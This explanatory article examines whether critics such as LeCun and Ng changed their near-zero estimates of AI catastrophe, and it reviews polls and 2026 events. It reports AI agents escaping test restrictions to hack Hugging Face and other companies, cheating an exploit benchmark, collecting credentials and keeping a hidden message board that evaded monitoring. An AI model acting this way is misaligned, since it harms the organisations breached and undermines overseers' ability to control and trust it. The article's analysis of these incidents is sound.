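# Have prominent critics changed their near-zero estimates of AI catastrophe?

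## What is a near-zero estimate of AI catastrophe, and which critics have stated one?

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of A. The term seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and for years it was a dark in-joke in those circles and among AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about where the technology was heading. It reached a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post about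 the danger, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

The estimates of AI catastrophe that frightened people were 10%, 20% and higher. But some equally well-known scientists and investors have put the chance at zero or negligibly above it, and most of them first did so in 2023. It is hard to tell whether they have since changed their minds, partly because people use "doom" to mean different things.

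### What the number measures

Some speakers mean literal extinction when they estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, uses a still broader definition. Its examples of doom include a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, from which humanity might recover. PauseAI also warns that speakers often leave out the time horizon. Some people give the chance of catastrophe *if* AI becomes smarter than humans, while others also account for their doubts about whether that will ever happen.

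None of these figures is based on measurement. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Yann LeCun, at the opposite end of the debate, also regards any estimate as a wild guess. A p(doom) is a statement of someone's belief, and it is still worth tracking because a change in the figure can reveal a change in that belief.

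A *near-zero estimate* is a stated probability below 1%, or a comparison or flat dismissal that implies one. The 1% cutoff is a convention that separates people who regard catastrophe as negligible from those with *low estimates*, roughly 1% to 5%, who usually think the risk deserves some work.

### Three ways to say almost zero

The plainest way to state a near-zero estimate is to give a number. Compilations of p(doom) values list Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, at 0%. Taken literally, that means catastrophe is impossible, not just unlikely. However, the figure is secondhand, and the date given with it, 19 June 2024, seems to be when a compiler looked up the source, a magazine article from March 2024.

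Some critics give a comparison instead of a number. The software engineer Grady Booch equated his p(doom) with the probability that all the oxygen in his room spontaneously moves to one corner and suffocates him. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each moves independently, the chance of finding all of them in one particular eighth of the room is 1/8 multiplied by itself 2.6 × 10²⁶ times, or one in a number with more than 200 trillion trillion zeros. Nobody has evidence about the future of AI that could support a probability like that. Booch was presumably making a joke with a serious point, and it supports little more than the "c. 0%" that compilers print beside his name. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), apparently the source for his entry, is dated 7 December 2023 in one index and 12 July 2023 in another reference; the day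 and month seem to have been swapped.

LeCun compares the risk of AI catastrophe to that of an asteroid. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when the debate broke out, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. PauseAI lists his p(doom) as "less likely than an asteroid". In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put it at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The percentage looks like someone's conversion of the asteroid comparison, and it isn't very reliable because the comparison doesn't specify a time period. For an event this rare, the chance per century is about a hundred times the chance per year. PauseAI's own ranking places LeCun's estimate, which has no stated period, next to the *yearly* risk of a shark attack.

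The firmer starting point for LeCun is a dismissal that gives no number. Fortune (2023) reported in June that he considered the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". (By September 2026 he was comparing the risk to nuclear war, a change that needs separate discussion.) It can be hard to tell how much a dismissal rules out. In the spring of 2023, LeCun argued online that AI systems would have to be specifically designed to want to take over. Some readers took this as a claim of zero risk. Others thought he meant that people would see trouble coming and decline to deploy the dangerous system, which is a prediction about human caution and leaves open how dangerous the technology might be.

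### Andrew Ng's dismissal, and the number he later attached

Andrew Ng's position is the best documented of the four. He co-founded the online education company Coursera, founded DeepLearning.AI, and teaches at Stanford. In late May 2023, a group of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 5 June, Ng posted on Twitter that he didn't understand how AI posed this risk and asked whom he should talk to about it. Fox Business reported the post in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. Lang (2023) treated the request as sincere and passed it on to LessWrong in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*.

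The request seems to have been sincere. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Ng (2023) repeated that he struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction, but added that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind because he highly regarded some of the people who disagreed. By Halloween he had held his conversations, and they had not changed his mind. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng (2023) called the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they came down to the claim that it could happen. He added that he could not prove that AI won't drive humanity extinct, any more than he could prove that Earth's radio signals won't lead hostile aliens here.

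Up to that point he had given no figure. Then on 6 December 2023 he took part in a US Senate forum on the risks of AI. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that he saw no "plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction", and went on to estimate the probability anyway. His method was to list the steps that a catastrophe needs, guess the chance of each, and multiply:

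- A top AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- No other leading AI system spots it and raises the alarm or stops it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human, for instance through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10,000,000 over the next 100 years. Ng pointed out that, at that rate, one would expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

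The arithmetic is correct, but the result is a weak estimate of p(doom). It covers only one scenario, and the chances of other routes to extinction would have to be added. The steps also aren't independent. A system capable of obtaining nuclear weapons despite the safeguards is probably also capable of hiding from other AI systems, so the second and third factors should be larger once the first step has happened in its dangerous form. The figure also excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Ng said that the calculation was hypothetical and that he had made debatable assumptions. He also wrote that he believed the risk of this scenario to be "vanishingly small" regardless, so the calculation illustrates his belief but doesn't seem to be the reason for it.

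Ng had already dismissed the risk before he gave a number in December, so the number doesn't mean that he changed his mind between June and the Senate forum.

### The people and their first statements

These four people form the core of the comparison.

| Person | Role at the time | First dated near-zero statement | Form | Whose number is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | June 2023, essay against the alarm; 0% traced to March 2024 | Dismissal, then a number | Secondhand; compilers rely on a magazine article |
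| Grady Booch | Software engineer | December 2023 (or July, if the other date is right), oxygen moving to a corner | Comparison | The comparison reads as his own; "c. 0%" is a compiler's rendering |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | June 2023, "preposterously ridiculous"; asteroid in print by April 2024 | Dismissal, then a comparison | "<0.01%" is probably a compiler's rendering |
| Andrew Ng | Founder of DeepLearning.AI, co-founder of Coursera | 5 June 2023, doesn't get how AI poses the risk | Dismissal, then an illustrative number | His own: 1 in 10,000,000 over 100 years |

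Andreessen's first entry is the essay on the benefits of AI that Ng recommended to his readers in June 2023. In Ng's summary, Andreessen argues that each new technology sets off a predictable moral panic and that the fear of AI is the latest.

All four critics are prominent enough that reporters or politicians wanted their opinion, and all four are on record and have been asked again since. That last condition skews the group somewhat, because it misses anyone who drifted from 0.1% to 5% without telling a journalist and anyone who lost interest. People who enjoy public argument are probably overrepresented, and they may be unusually attached to their positions.

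Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, don't belong in the table. Compilers list both at ">0%", which looks tiny in a column of percentages but rules out only zero and is compatible with 50%.

### What counts as a change of mind

A person who has stated a near-zero estimate can later do one of five things with it.

- *Unchanged*: the person repeats the figure, or gives an equivalent comparison or dismissal, for substantially the same event and period.
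- *Revised*: the person gives a new figure, higher or lower, for substantially the same event and period.
- *Qualified*: the later claim carries a date, a condition or a range that the earlier one lacked. Someone who once ruled out catastrophe altogether and now rules it out for the next ten years has qualified the claim.
- *Figure dropped*: the person still talks about the risk but has stopped giving a probability, or refuses to give one.
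- *No later statement found*: the public record is silent, and silence is weak evidence of anything.

The second and third are easy to confuse when a number and a date change together. If somebody goes from "0%" to "1% by 2100", the new figure covers only the period up to 2100, so the change counts as a qualification. This strict rule will miss some real changes in estimates, but the looser rule is worse because it counts changes that didn't happen.

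Estimates by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, show how that happens. In April 2023 he published several probabilities at once, including about 50% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that building it leads to human extinction. If one compiler recorded the 50% and another recorded the 20% three years later, Christiano would appear to have become much less worried, even though he published both estimates at the same time.

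### Two positions that people mistake for near-zero estimates

The first is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a long way off. In July 2023, Bengio estimated the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He used several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Someone who kept the second input at about 50% but lowered the first to 1% would get a product of 0.5%, which is near zero, while fearing human-level AI just as much. Such an estimate should rise quickly if AGI starts to look closer, while one based on confidence in human control would have no reason to.

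Andreessen's optimism, by contrast, depends little on AGI being far away. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely groups him with those who agree with the safety camp that AGI is possible but expect it to turn out very well. He might even welcome news that AI is improving faster than forecast.

The other position is that the harms AI does today deserve more attention than hypothetical ones. The usual example is Emily Bender, a linguist and persistent critic of the AI industry. In Ng's summary, she regards talk of doom as a distraction from "discrimination, surveillance, pollution of the information ecosystem, data theft, labor exploitation". Someone with a p(doom) of 0.001% could hold this view about priorities, but so could someone at 3% who thinks that today's harms are certain and that nobody knows what to do about the hypothetical ones. Ng holds two separate views: he lists bias, job displacement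 and concentration of power as real risks, and he also says he finds extinction implausible. He is in the table only because of the second view, and it would be a mistake to add Bender based on her priorities alone.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is harder to classify. He signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, but days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He said he had read the statement as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as something to take seriously without panicking. He dismissed the risk of extinction much as Ng did, but he gave no estimate for catastrophe in the broader sense, and he thought that risk serious enough to sign a warning about it.

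## What happened after 2023 that could have changed their minds?

A near-zero estimate of AI catastrophe usually depends on at least one of three beliefs: that dangerously powerful AI is a long way off, that AI systems do only what people tell them, or that people will notice trouble in time and keep control. These beliefs were hard to test in 2023, when the best-known AI products wrote text on request. By 2026, companies were running many agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by, for example, running code or using websites. Some of these agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

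### What the systems can do

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, which means at least one model had answered each of the other 700 (78%) correctly. That is a generous estimate of the models' ability, because it pools every model's attempts and may include answers obtained by cheating. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole test.

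The agents' actions outside the test are better evidence of their ability. Over several days they divided up work among themselves and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in another company's live systems. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", but he has a commercial interest in saying so because OpenAI sells them.

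This evidence makes it harder to argue that dangerous abilities are far off, at least in computer security. But attacking software suits AI unusually well, because an agent can try thousands of times and quickly find out whether an attempt worked. Success there is weaker evidence that AI can plan over years or build a weapon in a laboratory. Someone who thinks today's models lack something essential to general intelligence could accept every figure above and still expect AGI to be decades away. The evidence also does little to challenge optimism like Andreessen's, which doesn't depend on AGI being distant.

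### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on its models for the ExploitGym tests, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents got past both restrictions. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for solutions elsewhere, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt estimated that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July.

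This incident is the clearest evidence against the belief that AI systems do only what people tell them. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents had not simply misunderstood their instructions. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against reaching its goal.

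Nobody had designed the agents to break into other companies, either. OpenAI found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the behaviour more likely. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Seeking access to other people's computers is far short of taking over the world, but it is a kind of power-seeking that nobody asked for. It therefore counts against LeCun's 2023 argument that an AI would have to be specifically designed to want to take over.

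The incident can also be read more mildly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents also got in each other's way, and they gained nothing because they were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring didn't include.

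So the attack provides little evidence for the first step in Ng's calculation, in which an AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. It suggests a route his calculation left out, in which a system does serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

The evidence on whether people will keep control is mixed. An internal OpenAI team saw some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the agents' message board or what their communication meant. Staff then rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents had made another by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described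 the technical report as an account of warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company itself concluded that alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) had failed as much as security had.

Ng's calculation also relied on other leading AI systems to catch a rogue one. In July, agents running on a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the attacks. Nobody had assigned them to monitor other systems, so this isn't a fair test of AI monitoring, but it is a reason to doubt that AI systems will guard against rogue ones by default.

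People did regain control once they understood what was happening. OpenAI stopped the tests, quarantined the main model, delayed some of its training and reported no effect on customer data. Someone who expects humans to step in can reasonably count this as a success, though a late one. But Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the missed warnings in May and the recovery after 19 July therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements.

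The most authoritative reassurance is the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first need to become far better at planning on its own over long periods, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, getting into real-world systems and preventing people from switching it off. The July agents showed some ability in at least three of these areas, since they kept up a campaign for days, escaped notice for a while and got into real systems. They did not stop OpenAI from shutting down the tests. The finding still seems to hold after the attack, but it covers only the systems of 2026. A critic estimating the risk over a century needs a reason to think that later systems will have the same limits.

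### The other incidents

Besides the Hugging Face case, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists disclosures by Anthropic, whose agents had hacked four other companies, and by Meta, whose agents had hacked one. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had reached a German wiki and RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI called the actions "benign". ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that another OpenAI agent broke into a national health database in Australia while doing research, a case that came to light in September.

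*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand report on andreyex.ru, describes another incident on 20 October, in which about 40 agents in an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research organization Epoch AI. The experimenters had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up.

Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue AI agents, has counted 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reported the count, along with a median delay of 70 days between an incident's first action and its disclosure. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. It is hard to calculate a rate from the count because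 nobody has published the number of agent runs that went as intended. A growing count could reflect more agents, worse behaviour or more willingness to report it.

The count does show that unintended actions are not limited to one model or company. ITPro adds that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. A sceptic can find this reassuring, because it suggests that ordinary precautions would prevent many of these incidents. But the companies with the most expertise and the most to lose had not taken those precautions, and the belief that people will keep control depends partly on assumptions about what such companies will do.

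### The warnings from insiders

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post alarmed many people in September 2026, had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. He wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". According to The Nation, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, backed him up and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

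Hubinger's estimate is unusually specific, since it is for a named event within ten years. It is at least a million times Ng's 1 in 10,000,000, even though Ng allowed a hundred years. Two well-informed people that far apart must disagree about how the world works, rather than having just read different news stories, and a warning that gives only a number does little to settle that disagreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed on 12 September with an essay calling for a slower pace of development. He worried that within a year a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". His proposed remedies, such as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, were mostly voluntary. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack might be the last major warning shot and that it felt more than halfway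 to a full AI takeover. This was her personal view, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover.

These statements are mostly relevant to the belief that dangerous AI is far off, since people at the leading companies can see systems before the public does. But many people who work on AI safety took the job because they were already worried, so their worry in 2026 is only weak evidence that something has changed. Amodei had already put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

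Some critics go further and treat the warnings as advertising. Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of doom makes the software sound powerful, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown, calls the practice "doom trolling". The suspicion is most reasonable in Amodei's case, because his company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. It fits Coxon poorly, since, as The Nation pointed out, nobody has explained how an employee who attacks a company as he leaves is helping to market it.

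### What the public thinks

Opinion polls measure the public pressure on critics, since a scientist who dismisses a fear that most people share will have to keep defending that position. They can't show whether AI is dangerous, because most respondents know less about it than the critics do. Much of the increase in public worry had happened by 2023. Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The share was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, although among those under 30 it had risen from 42% in 2023 to 55%.

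The Pew question covers everything from job losses to chatbots. YouGov (2023) asked specifically about extinction, with a question on how concerned people were, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives a result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives one for June 2025.

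| Date | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Concern fell and then recovered, and in mid-2025 it was no higher than in 2023. The averages can hide a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

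The wording is also ambiguous. A respondent may be "concerned" because extinction seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. A Politico poll of 2,064 people on 13–15 September 2026 came closer to asking for a probability. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 17% were almost certain AI would destroy humanity one day, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% called the risk very small and 7% said there was none, so only roughly a fifth of respondents held views close to the critics'.

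Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on 30 September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the July attack. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is much higher than YouGov's figures, but a threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents.

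The public's worry doesn't seem to rest on a forecast of rapid progress either. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 37% thought it would be better in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%.

The critics may also be under less pressure than the headlines suggest. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken a few weeks before the attack. Of those voters, 27% thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

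## Has Yann LeCun's estimate changed?

LeCun's estimate probably hasn't changed. From the spring of 2023 to October 2026, he kept dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity, and none of his statements amounts to a higher estimate. It is harder to say what his estimate is. The figure of under 0.01% that compilers list for him doesn't seem to be his, and the two comparisons they credit to him could differ by a factor of thousands. He has explained his reasons far more fully than his number, and a few of those reasons have changed.

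### What he has said since 2023

LeCun has left an unusually full record of his views on AI risk. He told TIME, "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style" (*Yann LeCun*). In spring 2023 he argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. LeCun called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to react, "utterly impossible" (*Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*).

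One reader of that exchange asked LeCun about the risk and reported that he claimed to hold the same views as Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, neither of whom thought the threat was zero. In a Facebook discussion with Aaronson, LeCun said that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". That is about as close as he came to stating a probability himself, and he was describing other people's beliefs. Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and that Hinton had called extinction "not inconceivable".

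In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. He compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers eventually made safe, and said people could switch a machine off. TechSpot also quotes him as saying that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". His best-known phrase from that month is "preposterously ridiculous", which Taylor (2023) reported on 15 June in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) traces the phrase to MIT Technology Review and says he was talking about the fear of an AI takeover. It is therefore not evidence of what he thought about people using AI to cause a catastrophe.

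Misuse came up the same month at the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. LeCun later recalled asking Tegmark, a professor at MIT, why he wasn't worried that students in his nuclear physics class could be "baby Hitlers". He presumably meant that universities routinely teach dangerous knowledge without causing a catastrophe.

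That autumn he wrote on Twitter that prophecies of doom were misguided and "in any case, highly premature". Of these two objections, only the second gets weaker as AI improves.

The Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S.," he replied, according to TechSpot. He was presumably rejecting the threat, or the idea that current systems were anywhere near posing one. He can't have meant that AI will never become very smart, because in November 2023 he had predicted that AI assistants would eventually be smarter than people. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* covered the same interview, in which he said current systems were dumber than a cat.

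LeCun was still at Meta then. He left after twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs. According to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, the company is based in Paris and builds "world models", which LeCun expects to replace large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A world model predicts how a situation will develop and how a given action would change it. The move gave LeCun a commercial interest in the shortcomings of LLMs, but he had already been pointing them out publicly for years.

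By May 2026 LeCun was AMI Labs' executive chairman. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said some high-school students had become depressed after reading that AI would wipe out humanity. He also said there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. Most of the interview was about jobs and college, and he gave no probability of catastrophe.

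*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune on 1 October, contains what looks like LeCun's strongest statement. The headline is slightly wrong. In the article, LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents involving rogue AI agents and says he isn't worried "at all" about extinction. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) keeps the two remarks separate. Someone compiling estimates could easily turn the headline into a p(doom) of 0%, which LeCun didn't state.

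In the same interview he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded". He had used the same word while at Meta, when he wrote that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. His wording gives no sign that changing jobs affected his opinion of the alarm about AI.

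LeCun's most recent remarks on record seem to be from a panel in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow down development. He said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. That claim covers only current AI, but he added that a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He dismissed the same event in 2023, so his position counts as unchanged.

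### Where the figure of under 0.01% came from

In April 2024, TechRadar gave LeCun's estimate as "<0.01%", referring readers to an unnamed list of p(doom) values rather than quoting him. The list was very probably PauseAI's, because TechRadar and PauseAI's list both call LeCun, Hinton and Bengio "godfathers of AI" and both give a biological weapon and a nuclear war as examples of doom.

PauseAI's list probably included the asteroid comparison before TechRadar's article did. An early version of PauseAI's page already has the comparison, and that version is probably from the winter of 2023–24, a few months before the article. It mentions Emmett Shear's brief spell as head of OpenAI in November 2023, but still describes Jan Leike as OpenAI's alignment lead, a job he left in May 2024. It also uses survey results from 2022, which PauseAI later replaced with results from 2023. Other compilers then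 cited TechRadar, which made the figure look better sourced than it was.

None of these sources quotes LeCun giving a percentage. It is also unknown when or where he made the asteroid comparison. He may have said "under 0.01%" somewhere, but that would be odd because he regards every such number as a wild guess. It's safer to attribute the figure to a compiler.

The 0.01% figure is also a poor conversion of LeCun's asteroid comparison. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in 1,000,000 over the next century. 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity this century, "under 0.01%" is true but suggests a much higher estimate than his.

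### From an asteroid to a nuclear holocaust

In September 2026 Axios quoted LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but gave no date or occasion for the remark. It introduced him as the founder of AMI Labs, which was his job when the article came out but not necessarily when he made the remark. It's therefore uncertain whether the nuclear comparison is newer than the asteroid one.

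If the nuclear comparison is newer than the asteroid one, it looks at first like a big retreat. Suppose the chance of a nuclear holocaust is 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. An AI catastrophe could then be less likely than a nuclear holocaust but still almost 100,000 times as likely as an extinction-level asteroid. Even if the nuclear risk were only 1 in 1,000 per century, the upper limit on AI risk would be 1,000 times higher than under the asteroid comparison.

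But both comparisons only set an upper limit on LeCun's estimate. Someone who puts AI doom at 1 in 10,000,000 could truthfully make both, and "a lot less likely" doesn't specify how much less, so his estimate may not have changed at all.

There are also good reasons to prefer the nuclear comparison. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* separates threats from outside, such as asteroids, from threats that people create, such as war. AI belongs in the second group. People can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from past impacts, but they have no such record for a technology that doesn't exist yet. LeCun had been contrasting AI with nuclear weapons since at least autumn 2023, when he wrote that people design nuclear weapons to wipe out cities and AI to amplify human intelligence.

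The change therefore looks like one of wording. It might be a faint sign of lower confidence, since he apparently didn't repeat the stronger comparison. However, within a month of Axios' article, he told Fortune that he wasn't worried at all.

### Why he thinks the risk is so small

LeCun's argument has four main premises: LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, engineers can build future systems around objectives and guardrails, and progress will be gradual enough for people to correct mistakes.

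LeCun's view of LLMs has changed the most. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote that their reasoning and planning abilities were very limited, and that making them bigger and training them on more data wouldn't fix this. He placed them "largely on the retrieval side" of a range from looking up answers to reasoning. In May 2026 he still told Axios that AI tools were "not very good at reasoning". But in Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already built up, except in mathematics and software development.

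His view of when human-level AI will arrive has been steadier, partly because it has been vague. In November 2023 he described a research lab, evidently Meta's, whose leaders believed human-level AI was not "just around the corner" and would take a while. In May 2026 he said that today's methods wouldn't get there "for quite a while". The expected wait had not noticeably shortened in two and a half years. Neither statement includes a year, so it's hard to see what would have proved either wrong by now.

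The exception for mathematics and software is a bigger concession than it sounds, because AI research consists largely of those two things. A system that excelled only at them might still speed up the development of its successors. LeCun once wrote that LLMs "don't even know how to climb stairs", but such a system could also do a lot of damage over the internet without any physical skills, for example by breaking into servers.

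The limits of LLMs could at most delay the danger, because LeCun expects another kind of AI to overtake people eventually. He founded a company to work on it. He therefore has to rely on his other premises for any estimate that covers the next century.

LeCun still rejects the idea that AI would want to dominate people. In 2023 he said people were projecting human nature onto machines, and in 2026 he called the idea of a takeover science fiction. He is right that intelligence and ambition are different, since a chess program can beat every human player without wanting anything.

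The best reply is that an AI doesn't need ambition to be dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computers, more access and nobody able to switch you off. A capable system might therefore seek power as a means to some ordinary end, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need a desire for conquest to collect credentials in this way.

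LeCun proposes building the right goals into the system, a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system would use a world model to predict the results of each action it could take, score those results against objectives set by its designers, and choose the action with the best score. Some objectives would be guardrails that apply to every task, such as not hurting people. An LLM produces text piece by piece without checking the outcome against a fixed set of objectives. In 2023 LeCun concluded that future systems built like LLMs would still be "difficult to control".

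LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient. *Munk AI debate*, an analysis by someone who disagrees with him about the risk, identifies this design as probably the main source of their disagreement. It argues that his approach would produce AIs that pursue their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity".

Part of the difficulty is writing the objectives. Designers have to turn "don't hurt people" into something a machine can score, and any formula they choose will probably get some situations wrong. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find those situations. A better world model makes this worse in one respect, because it helps the system find more of the designers' mistakes. LeCun could reply that engineers will find and fix the mistakes while the systems are still weak. Nobody has built a human-level system of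 this kind, so the question is as open as it was in 2023.

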